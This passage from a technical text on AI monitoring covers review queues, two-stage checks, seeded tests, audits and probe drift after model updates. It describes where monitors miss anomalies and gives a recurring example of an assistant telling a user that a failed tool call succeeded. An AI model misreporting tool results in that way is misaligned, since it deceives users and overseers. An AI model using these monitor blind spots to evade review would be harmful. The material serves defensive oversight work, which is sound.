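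A service can estimate $p$ from the record of earlier flags instead of the monitor's confidence. If reviewers have found that one flag in 600 is a true anomaly, the service can use 1/600 as $p$ for the next flag, however confident the monitor is. At that value, review is the best choice in the table. The estimate is crude because it treats all flags alike, but it is based on observed, similar cases. Separate estimates for each product or score range would improve it as reviews accumulate.

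### Matching cases to reviewers

Chow's rule treats reviewers as interchangeable, but a Swahili speaker and a programmer will be good at different cases. "Learning to defer" methods train a system to predict, for each case, whether a particular expert's verdict would be better than the automatic one. When experts have limited time, the system must also decide which cases to send them.

One method estimates how much loss each reviewer would prevent on each case, then assigns cases to prevent the most total loss without exceeding any reviewer's daily capacity. In this invented example, each reviewer has time for one more case.

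| Flagged conversation | Loss averted by Reviewer A, who reads Swahili and code | Loss averted by Reviewer B, who reads only code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent task in English | $100 | $80 |
| Medicine chat in Swahili | $90 | $20 |

The highest value in the table is for Reviewer A on the agent task. If A takes that task, B gets the Swahili chat, and the two reviews avert $120 in total. If A takes the chat and B takes the task, they avert $170, or 42% more. A rule that always sends the most valuable case to the best reviewer would miss the better assignment. A standard optimisation program can find the best assignment for 1,200 cases and 20 reviewers.

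Estimating each reviewer's skill is difficult because each one at the invented service sees only about 25 true anomalies a year. If a reviewer recognised 20 of 25, their estimated accuracy would be 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. Skill on past anomalies may also be a poor predictor of skill on the next kind. A service will probably get most of the benefit of matching inputs to reviewers from simple rules, such as sending Swahili to people who read Swahili.

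### A second automatic check

A second automatic check can remove some flags before they reach reviewers, so the first check can use a much looser threshold than reviewers alone could support. Suppose the novelty flag has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 45%, the optimistic figure used earlier, and that a slower language model then reads every flagged conversation. The model passes on 1% of the false flags and 90% of the true ones.

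| Stage | Conversations a day | True anomalies among them |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| After the novelty flag | About 100,000 | 4.5 |
| After the second check | About 1,000 | 4.05 |

The recalls multiply, so the two stages catch 45% × 90%, or 40.5%, of the true anomalies. Reviewers receive about 1,000 flags, about four of which are real. A single strict threshold gave them 1,200 flags with two true anomalies. If the second check costs one cent per conversation, checking all 100,000 flags costs $1,000 a day, while human review at $5 each would cost $500,000.

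*SkillGate* (2026) reduces the computation in its second stage by shortening the language model's input. It checks the "skill" files that coding agents load for malicious instructions. A lightweight filter finds nothing suspicious in 67% of the files, and these skip the second stage. For the rest, the model gets up to 20 excerpts around the suspicious passages, with a limit of 8,000 characters, and labels the file safe, suspicious or malicious. Using at most five excerpts saves more computation but slightly lowers accuracy. A novelty score for a whole conversation doesn't identify suspicious passages, so a second check would usually have to process the whole conversation.

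#### When both checks make the same mistake

The multiplication is valid only if 90% is the second check's recall on the anomalies that the first check flags, but developers are more likely to have measured it on known attacks. One monitor has already missed every true anomaly in the queue, and a second monitor with similar training may miss them too.

Suppose half of the 4.5 flagged anomalies are hidden tool failures, and the second model also learned from conversations in which tool calls always succeeded. If it recognises 10% of the hidden failures and 90% of the other anomalies, its recall is 50%. The two stages together then catch 22.5% of true anomalies, or 2.25 a day, which is hardly more than the single strict threshold catches.

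Shared mistakes can also overload reviewers. If 5,000 of the 100,000 flags are harmless Swahili conversations and the second model reads Swahili poorly, it might send 60% of them to reviewers. That would add 3,000 false flags to the roughly 950 it sends from the other conversations at its advertised 1% rate. Reviewers would receive more than three times what they can read.

The second check should therefore use different evidence from the first. For the failed playlist call, a simple program could compare what the assistant told the user with the tool's error code. It would catch the lie without training on tool failures, but it wouldn't detect most other anomalies.

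*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, quotes a description of the two-stage check the company runs on its staff's use of its models. First, Claude models read samples of the traffic and look for behaviour such as deception or sabotage. A second stage then removes common kinds of false positive and summarises the most worrying cases, and researchers read about 50 of these a week.

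According to thezvi, the second stage cuts false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discards most of the true positives. A 185-fold cut would reduce 100,000 false flags to about 540. But if the first stage catches 45% of true anomalies and the second keeps fewer than half of those, the two stages together catch less than 22.5%. He considers such losses tolerable if they are roughly random, because a model that misbehaves often will still get caught. He worries more about losses that follow a pattern, which could hide one kind of misbehaviour every time.

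### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic described a system called self-assessment that does this kind of triage on customers' conversations. Claude judges the safety of a conversation immediately after writing each response. Business Today reports that the assessment, which users don't see, can include a reason, a category of harm, a priority level and whether Claude refused. Anthropic uses it to choose conversations for later review. The assessment doesn't block anything by itself, and other safeguards still work in real time.

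On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more compute-intensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It needs little extra computing because Claude has already processed the conversation. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali news report, says each check adds about ten tokens and that computing rises by less than 2%, compared with about 24% for an earlier Anthropic safeguard.

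The priority level is essential because at a 1% false-positive rate the hypothetical service's reviewers could read only the most urgent 1.2% of flags. Anthropic's older *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* also describes a prioritised queue, with people auditing the automated systems and deciding unclear cases.

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, not recall over all harmful conversations. Suppose the expensive classifier finds 80% of harmful conversations. Self-assessment then finds 78% of those, or 62.4% of the total, plus an unknown part of the 20% that the classifier missed. Its true recall could be from 62.4% to 82.4%.

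Self-assessment detects misuse, not novelty, but it can still recognise some misuse that its training left out. Prothom Alo reports that after researchers removed some examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, Claude still detected 90% of these threats. That is far better than most results on MOOD's held-out failures, but the tests aren't equivalent. A large language model's other training data includes a great deal about fraud, and the researchers chose kinds of harm they already knew.

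Self-assessment, used as a second check after a novelty flag, could probably dismiss a harmless joke in Swahili. It is less promising for the failed playlist call, where the assistant is at fault and the model that congratulated the user would be judging its own message. If the model misread the error the first time, it may well misread it again.

### When the queue is full

Even a good second check won't keep every burst within capacity. Once reviewers have no time left, the service has four options:

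- **Let through:** the conversation continues as if the detector had not flagged it. Users notice nothing, but an attacker can fill the queue with strange, harmless messages and then send the dangerous one.
- **Hold:** the conversation or action waits for a reviewer. This uses up future reviews, so it works only if the team has spare capacity.
- **Sample:** reviewers read a random selection of the overflow. If they keep 300 reviews for 2,400 extra flags, each flag has a 12.5% chance of review. An attacker can't predict which ones they will read, and the team learns roughly what the overflow contains, but most of it still needs another response.
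- **Restrict:** the assistant continues with fewer permissions or a weaker model, or refuses. This handles any number of flags, but an attacker who floods the queue can make the service worse for harmless users.

The costs from Chow's rule can help to choose between them. Suppose again that one flag in 600 is real and that wrongly refusing a user costs $50. Suppose also that reduced permissions cost a harmless user $10 and prevent 80% of the loss from a true anomaly. If no reviewer is available, the expected cost of each flag depends on how large that loss would be.

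| Loss from a true anomaly | Let through | Reduce permissions | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1.67 | $10 | $50 |
| $50,000 | $83 | $27 | $50 |
| $1 million | $1,667 | $343 | $50 |

Letting the conversation through is cheapest when the potential loss is below about $7,500. Reducing permissions is better from there to about $120,000, and refusing is better above that. These limits depend on invented costs, but no single default suits every product. Letting every flagged input through when the service is busy accepts too much risk from a payment agent, while refusing them all annoys thousands of people chatting about games.

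It should make these choices before the queue fills. During a burst, staff can see the complaints from users they have restricted, but they can't yet see the harm from conversations they have let through, so they will be tempted to relax the rules. A written policy also lets engineers build and test each response. The invented service might adopt this one:

| Flagged input | While it waits for review | If the queue is full |
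|---|---|---|
| Chat about a game | Continues | Continues, with a random sample for reviewers |
| Chat about medicine doses | Continues without specific doses | Keeps the restriction, and the user learns why |
| Agent's payment | The payment waits, but the agent can do other work | The service cancels the payment after a day and tells the user |

A restriction needs a time limit or a way to appeal. Otherwise a harmless user at the bottom of the review queue could remain restricted for weeks.

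### Flags without review and bans without release

A sensible policy can still fail because of the software that implements it. Anthropic disclosed such a failure in its August 2026 risk report. Its bioweapons classifiers were supposed to protect the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging there. Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people.

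Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about as many as the hypothetical team can read in a day. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attack a model to test it, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 of the last group, along with 30 of the test attacks. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This review would also have missed any dangerous conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to mark.

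Counting the flags might have exposed the problem much sooner. Even at the invented service's strict flag rate of 0.012%, 133 million exchanges would produce about 16,000 flags. If reviewers on a platform that busy receive no flags for a month, the most likely explanation is a fault.

Discord, a chat platform, had the opposite problem in 2026. Its systems compare uploaded images with known harmful material, and they wrongly matched some harmless ones. Windows Central quotes the company as saying it meant to pause an account's uploads while a person reviewed the image. Instead, a bug banned the account, and the ban stayed in place after the reviewer cleared the image. Discord's technology chief, quoted by GMX, said about 200 users were banned over images of grids, such as chessboards, and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless images. Discord has since lifted the bans.

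According to Discord, people reviewed the images, but the bans came before their decisions and the decisions had no effect, so adding reviewers would not have helped. Discord could have found the bug by counting the accounts that reviewers had cleared but were still banned, a number that should always be close to zero.

Both faults were in the steps after the detector, so a test of the detector's recall or false alarms would not find them. A service can test these steps by sending a few artificial flags through the live system every day. Engineers can check that each flag reaches a reviewer, that the intended restriction takes effect, and that the restriction ends when the reviewer clears the account.

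## Finding the anomalies that the flag and the reviewers miss

Even when every flag reaches a reviewer, a service loses true anomalies in two places. Some score below the threshold, so nobody reads them. Others raise the flag, but the reviewer who reads them decides they are harmless. The share that the service catches is therefore a product:

$$\text{overall recall} = \text{detector's recall} \times \text{reviewers' hit rate}$$

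The hit rate is the share of flagged true anomalies that reviewers recognise. The calculations for the invented service have so far used a hit rate of 100%, which is too high. At the usual threshold, the detector flags 2 of the day's 10 true anomalies. If reviewers recognise 70% of those, overall recall is 20% × 70%, or 14%. On average, the service then catches 1.4 true anomalies a day, reviewers miss 0.6, and the detector fails to flag the other 8.

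Because the rates multiply, raising the hit rate from 70% to 90% would help as much as raising the detector's recall from 20% to about 26%. Unlike an unflagged anomaly, a wrongly cleared one also enters the service's records as a confirmed harmless case, and the account gets back any permissions it had lost.

### How often people miss rare targets

People miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers look for a tool in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport X-rays, and changed only how often a tool was there. The miss rate rose more than fourfold when tools became rare.

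Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults and found a possible cause. Ten could not change an answer, and they missed about as many rare tools as Wolfe's observers had. The other ten could press a key to correct their previous answer, and the effect of rarity mostly disappeared. They had noticed many of the tools but pressed "absent" out of habit. Participants answered in less than three seconds on average, so a reviewer who spends seven minutes on a conversation is less likely to make this mistake. However, Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, point out that letting people correct their answers doesn't remove the effect in harder searches.

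Breast cancer screening is a closer parallel to a review queue. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported spotting an added case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

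The most extreme figures come from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in bags. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches from the game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 banned items appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

| Search | Missed when rare | Missed when more common |
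|---|---|---|
| Tools, Wolfe and colleagues | 30% (in 1% of pictures) | 7% (in 50%) |
| Tools, no corrections, Fleck and Mitroff | 31% (in 2%) | 10% (in 50%) |
| Tools, corrections allowed, Fleck and Mitroff | 10% (in 2%) | 4% (in 50%) |
| Cancers, Evans and colleagues | 30% (in about 1% of cases) | 12% (in 50%) |
| Banned items in the phone game | 73% (each under 0.15%) | 8% (each over 1%) |

In the invented queue, one flag in 600 (0.17%) is a true anomaly, close to the rate of the rarest items in the game. Any single kind of anomaly, such as a hidden tool failure, is even rarer.

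Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that training didn't stop new screeners from missing rare targets. The screeners searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that they did better on the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

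The effect doesn't appear in every search. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy.

### When nearly every alarm is false

A related problem is alarm fatigue, in which people who have seen many false alarms trust the alarm less and respond more slowly or less carefully. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested part of this with 51 participants, recruited mostly from computing courses and mailing lists and a university's IT security office. Each played a junior security analyst and judged 50 simulated alarms about users who had logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Of these alarms, 25 were false for one group and 43 for the other.

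| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks passed to a senior analyst | 83% | 86% |
| Share of those passed on that were real | 80% | 33% |
| All alarms judged correctly | 74% | 76% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The group with more false alarms didn't miss significantly more attacks, although its average hit rate was lower, at 69% against 78%. Most of the fall in precision, from 80% to 33%, came from the smaller share of real alarms. The first group's medians imply that it wrongly passed on about 21% of false alarms. If it had judged 43 false alarms and 7 real ones in the same way, its precision would have been about 39%. The extra time is clearer evidence of a change in behaviour than the fall in precision. One participant in the second group admitted to passing on many doubtful cases so that no threat would go unnoticed.

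That caution may not last. The sessions took about an hour, while fatigue can build up over months. The invented queue is also far more extreme, with 99.8% of its flags false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites an earlier phishing experiment in which detection suffered only when 99% of alarms were false. It also cites research in which people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on it about that often. A reviewer who did the same with a flag that is right once in 600 times would almost never act on it. Reviewers can avoid guessing from the flag's accuracy by reading the conversation, provided it contains enough evidence to show whether the flag is right.

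### From X-rays to transcripts

The exact miss rates probably don't transfer to people reading AI transcripts. An observer searching a picture for a tool knows what a tool looks like and needs only seconds to check. A transcript reviewer has to follow an argument or a chain of commands and may not know what kind of failure to expect. The extra reading time should reduce careless misses, but not knowing exactly what to look for should increase other misses. After hundreds of harmless cases, both observers and reviewers seem likely to give an ambiguous one the benefit of the doubt.

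Direct evidence is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that empirical research has only begun to explore how people oversee AI systems in real settings. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail visibly, and sometimes had a defect that passed every check. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. The failed playlist call is similar, because the assistant's cheerful message gives the reader no reason to look at the error code.

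A better display may not stop reviewers from missing anomalies. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the record of a computer-using agent's steps. With the usual display, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly changed their accuracy. The lowest hit rate comes from *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), where human auditors fully identified the sabotage in 17% of cases.

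These studies looked at whether people find errors in an agent's work, but didn't compare rare errors with common ones. So the 70% in the invented example is a guess taken from radiology, and a service has to measure its own figure.

### Known anomalies in the queue and in the traffic

A seeded test hides a known anomaly among real cases and checks whether anyone catches it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, which airports use to add a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls too low has to retrain. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could audit radiologists in the same way by inserting mammograms.

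Seeds placed directly in the review queue measure the reviewers' hit rate, while seeds placed in live traffic measure the hit rate of the whole process, because the detector must flag them, the software must deliver them and a reviewer must recognise them.

Suppose the invented service puts 40 seeds a day in the review queue and 100 in the traffic. If the detector flags 20 of the 100 and reviewers recognise 14 of those, overall recall on the seeds is 14%. The detector missed 80 seeds because they scored below the threshold, and reviewers missed another 6. If flagged seeds never reach the queue, the cause is a software fault like the one that switched off logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms. After ten days and 1,000 traffic seeds, the estimate of overall recall is accurate to within about 2 percentage points.

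Real anomalies are too rare to measure a reviewer's skill, and nobody would know about the ones the reviewer wrongly cleared. The team's queue therefore includes 60 seeds a day, which are known anomalies planted among the real cases, or three per reviewer. Ten days of seeds are enough to estimate the team's hit rate to within about 4 percentage points, and 60 days are enough to estimate each reviewer's to within about 7.

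Seeds can also make reviewers better at finding anomalies, at least of the kinds the seeds contain. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of ordinary trials. Mixing in extra trials that always contained a T, and revealing it afterwards, raised detection in the ordinary trials without increasing false alarms. In another experiment, people looked for both a T and an O, but seeding only Ts didn't make them better at finding an O. In a third experiment, which tracked eye movements, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked first at items resembling the letter that the seeds contained most often, but didn't inspect more items before giving up.

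Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. For the same total effort, they compared having two people read every image with having one person read it and using the time saved for extra images with known targets. The extra images brought the share with a target to 44%. In their test with simulated tumours, both hits and false alarms rose, and they found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with a tumour from those without. For the invented team, more false alarms from reviewers might be acceptable, since each requires only a second look by a colleague.

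The service should create its seeds from test accounts, so that no real customer loses access, and leave the seeds out of the reference set. It should also mix the seeds with real flags in the same queue. If reviewers can recognise a seed by its format, the test measures only whether they notice the format, not whether they can identify an anomaly.

A seeded test is limited mainly because its designers can seed only what they have imagined. Feng and colleagues' monitor caught most jailbreaks but almost no insecure code, so a team that seeded only jailbreaks would not know how much insecure code got through. The experiment with Ts and Os suggests that reviewers would have the same blind spot. It helps to ask people outside the detector's team to write some of the seeds and to copy failures that users report, but neither method can represent a failure that nobody has noticed yet.

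### Why random audits can't measure recall

The obvious way to find unimagined failures is to read random conversations that the detector didn't flag. At the invented service, 8 unflagged conversations in 10 million are true anomalies. The chance that a random sample of $n$ conversations, drawn over many days, contains at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0000008)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed anomaly, the team must read about 3.7 million conversations, which would take more than eight years even if it did nothing else. One find would also be too few to estimate the total number of misses well. Estimating it to within 50% takes about 15 finds, which means reading about 19 million conversations, even if reviewers recognise every anomaly they read.

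An audit can find no anomalies even when the detector misses thousands a day. If the team reads 1,200 random unflagged conversations and all are harmless, it can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.25% of unflagged conversations are anomalies, which still allows up to about 25,000 misses a day.

Random reading does work for common problems, such as a new product that leads the monitor to misjudge 1% of all traffic.

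### Sampling just below the threshold

An audit finds more if it concentrates on conversations that nearly raised the flag, where true anomalies are less rare. The sample is then lopsided, but a weight for each find corrects this. If a conversation had probability $\pi$ of entering the sample, it counts as $1/\pi$ conversations:

$$\text{estimated number of misses} = \sum_{\text{anomalies found}} \frac{1}{\pi}$$

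The Horvitz-Thompson estimator estimates the number of anomalies among unflagged conversations by counting each one the audit finds as 1 divided by its chance of selection. An anomaly with a 1% chance of selection adds 100 to the estimate if the audit selects it and 0 otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The estimator is unbiased only if every unflagged conversation has some chance of selection, so the audit must also sample some of the lowest-scoring conversations.

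The next table divides 240 audits a day among three score ranges. It uses the toy example's distributions, without benign novelty, and assumes for now that reviewers recognise every anomaly.

| Score | Conversations a day | True anomalies among them | Audits a day | Weight of one find | Expected finds a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 4.25 | 20,700 | 2.6 | 160 | 129 | 7.4 |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 417,500 | 3.5 | 60 | 7,000 | 0.2 |
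| Below 2.5 | 9.56 million | 1.8 | 20 | 478,000 | 0.001 |

The team would expect to find between seven and eight anomalies a year. If it instead chose its 240 conversations a day completely at random, it would expect to find one about every 14 years.

Suppose the team finds seven anomalies in the top range during the first year and none below it. With a weight of 129 each, they represent about 900 anomalies a year, or 2.5 a day, which is close to the true 2.6. With so few finds, the plausible range is about 1 to 5 a day. If seeded tests show that reviewers recognise only 70% of the anomalies they read, the team should divide the estimate by 0.7.

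The number of anomalies in the lower score ranges remains almost unknown. The estimated total is unbiased on average but can be badly wrong in any one year, because a single find between 2.5 and 3.5 would raise it by 19 a day. Even if the audit found nothing in that range for a year, there could still be up to 57 anomalies a day there. If it found nothing below 2.5, there could still be nearly 4,000 a day there. Moving more audits to the lowest scores would steady the estimated total somewhat, but the team would lose most of the finds. No sample small enough for the team to review can give the detector's overall recall, so the team should report each range separately and use the audit to discover what the detector narrowly misses.

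### When only flagged inputs have labels

A service that skips audits labels only what its detector flags, so its records don't show what the detector misses. Suppose 5 of the 10 daily anomalies are jailbreaks and 5 are hidden tool failures, and the detector flags 2 of the jailbreaks and none of the tool failures. After a year, even if the reviewers make no mistakes, the service has records of 730 jailbreaks and no tool failures.

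Recall calculated from those records will be 100%, because they include only anomalies that the detector flagged. Seeds based on past cases will be jailbreaks, and a monitor trained on confirmed cases will learn more about jailbreaks but continue to pass the tool failures as "safe".

The records also make comparisons between detectors misleading. Suppose that each day a new detector flags 1 of the 2 recorded jailbreaks and 4 of the tool failures. It catches 5 anomalies while the old one catches 2, but its recall measured against the records is half that of the old one. If engineers treat unlabelled conversations as harmless, the 4 tool failures also count as false alarms. The service can correct for this by having reviewers label a sample of the conversations on which the two detectors disagree before choosing between them.

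Besides the missing labels, some labels will be wrong. At a hit rate of 70%, reviewers would label about 220 of the 730 jailbreaks "harmless". These errors matter even more if the service later uses the labels to move the threshold.

### Dividing the 1,200 reviews

One reasonable division for the invented service gives 900 reviews a day to flags, 240 to audits and 60 to seeds.

| Use | Reviews a day | What the service gets | In a burst |
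|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 900 | Most of the anomalies it catches | Continues, highest value first |
| Audits of unflagged conversations | 240 | Examples of what the detector narrowly misses | Waits |
| Seeds | 60 | The reviewers' hit rate and a check of the whole chain | Continues |

Flagged conversations get the largest share of human review because they contain the most anomalies. A conversation that scores very close to 4.25 has a one in 1,800 chance of being a true anomaly, compared with one in 7,800 for the average conversation in the audit's top range and one in 1.25 million for a random unflagged one. Cutting flags from 1,200 to 900 lowers the detector's recall from 20% to 18%. With a 70% hit rate, this means the service catches about one fewer anomaly every eight days.

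The 60 seeds account for part of that loss, because the same reviews would catch about one anomaly every six weeks if used on flags just above the threshold. The seeds make up for this if they raise the reviewers' hit rate by between one and two percentage points. The gain in Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment was 7.6 points, though on a much simpler task. The service should keep seeding during bursts, because reviewers in a hurry may miss more.

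The audits are harder to justify by the number of anomalies they find. The same 240 reviews would catch about 35 anomalies a year if they were used on flagged cases, but they find only about five as audits. However, the service should keep about that many reviews free for bursts anyway, and reviewers can use the free time for audits because audits can be postponed. The service should still draw the audit sample every day, including the busiest days, or it will never audit an attack wave. If too many audits pile up, the team can discard some at random and increase the weights of the rest.

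The service should adjust these shares as results come in. If reviewers consistently catch 95% of seeds, half as many seeds would be enough to monitor the hit rate. If the rate is low, the service might have two people read each flag, which halves the number of flags the team can handle. With all 1,200 reviews used for flags and a 70% hit rate, single reading catches 1.40 anomalies a day. Reading the top 600 twice catches 1.45 if the two readers' mistakes are independent, but Chen and Howe note that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. At a 50% hit rate, the figures are 1.0 and 1.2, so a second reader could be worthwhile. The service can test whether a second reader would help by sending the same seeds to two reviewers and counting how often both clear them.

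## How the threshold shifts as traffic changes and flags accumulate

A threshold produces the intended number of flags only while live conversations score like those in the reference set. When the scores drift, the same threshold can give the team more flags than it can review, or almost none. A new threshold usually fixes the workload, but some changes also distort the novelty score, and then the distance measure used to compute it needs refitting before the threshold is reset.

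### Four causes of drift

| Change | What moves | Threshold | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users or a new language | The mix of conversations; familiar kinds score as before | New one, ideally separate for the group | Add reviewed examples of the new kind |
| New product | The mix, and often the length of a review unit | New one for the product | Add reviewed examples |
| Update of the model whose activations a probe reads | The activations of every conversation | New one, after refitting | Refit |
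| Retraining of the monitor | The monitor's own activations, and which inputs it has learned from | New one, after refitting | Refit, with the new training data included |

Updating the underlying model moves all the points that represent stored conversations, so the old average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ no longer describe them. Refitting means running those conversations through the new model and recalculating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which takes computing time but no new labels. Traffic in a new language doesn't move the old points, so their distances remain valid.

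Distances are especially sensitive to such updates. If an update shifts all the activations by the same vector $\delta$, the average squared distance from the old centre grows by

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

which is positive whatever the direction of the shift. Take the earlier ideal case with 3,600 activations and a typical distance of 60, and suppose for simplicity that the activations are independent. If each one shifts by a fifth of its standard deviation, the typical distance rises only to 61.2. But a threshold that used to flag 0.012% of conversations now flags about 2.3%, or 230,000 a day. Real distances vary more than this ideal case allows, so the jump would be smaller.

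When the main model changes, a separate guard model that reads only text still produces the same activations for the same text. But the main model's replies may become longer or differently worded, which changes the guard model's traffic.

### Activation probes after a model update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of update to the models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile and probes for refusals the least. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the information was usually still in the model but had moved.

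Probes can fail much faster while a model is still in training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), their performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

A probe can also flag far too much after a model update even when its AUROC stays the same. If the update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this with public models. They set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the model with a later version and counted the false alarms again. False alarms at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any comparison.

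| Update | False alarms, relative to before | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 times | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 times | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.3 times | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 times | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

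The last row is the most dangerous for a review team. Recall halved, but false alarms fell to about one-eighteenth of their former rate, so the review queue would have looked reassuringly short.

False alarms also rose more at stricter thresholds. The first Mistral update increased them 17-fold at the 1% threshold but only fivefold at 5%. The increase could be even larger at 0.012%, though Shire and Kim didn't test a rate that low.

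Two repairs need no new labels. The first is to reset the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the result, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The second is realignment, which learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones so that the frozen probe can be applied to them. Duan found that realignment repaired all 111 stale probes in one set of tests, as measured by AUROC. But when Shire and Kim tried it with a map fitted by ridge regression, false alarms were still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every comparison, so a service that realigns its probes still has to reset the threshold.

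The threshold still needs to be checked after a model update, even when the evidence on ranking is encouraging. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes from four base models unchanged to their successors and judged them by how well they ranked prompts. Shire and Kim report that the transferred probes flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each prompt by its position relative to a fixed set of anchor prompts. These coordinates change little if an update moves the prompt and the anchors together, but a threshold on them would still need to be checked.

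All these studies used classifiers, not novelty scores. Refitting a Mahalanobis distance achieves the same thing as realignment and takes little compute, so there is rarely a reason to keep the old fit.

### A new language at 1% of traffic

A change in who uses the service can be just as disruptive. Suppose the invented service opens in a new country, and 100,000 of its 10 million daily conversations are now in a language the monitor has never seen. At the 98.4% flag rate that Feng and colleagues measured for harmless Swahili, the new language would add 98,400 flags a day. At the 7.6% rate they measured with 20 examples of the language in the fitted data, it would still add 7,600 flags a day, more than six times what the team can read. Both rates were measured at MOOD's 1% threshold, and the service's stricter threshold would give lower ones. Even if nothing else raised a flag, the rate for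 the new language would have to be below 1.2% for the team to keep up.

We can illustrate the choices with the toy example by assuming that the new language's scores follow the bell curve used earlier for benign novelty (average 4.25, standard deviation 1) and that all ten true anomalies are in the established languages.

| Rule | Threshold | Flags a day | True anomalies reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
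| Frozen threshold, with 1,200 flags read at random | 4.25 | 51,200 | One every 21 days |
| Threshold that follows recent scores | 6.51 | 1,200 | One every 100 days |
| Separate thresholds | 4.25 and 7.92 | 1,200 | Two a day |

A frozen threshold flags every conversation above the same score, so a rise in flags reveals a real change in the scores but also gives reviewers more work. A threshold that follows recent scores keeps the workload at 1,200 flags, but a flag then means only that a conversation scored higher than 99.988% of recent traffic. Here that traffic includes a large, harmless group with high scores, so the team finds fewer anomalies than it would by reviewing a random sample of the conversations above the frozen threshold.

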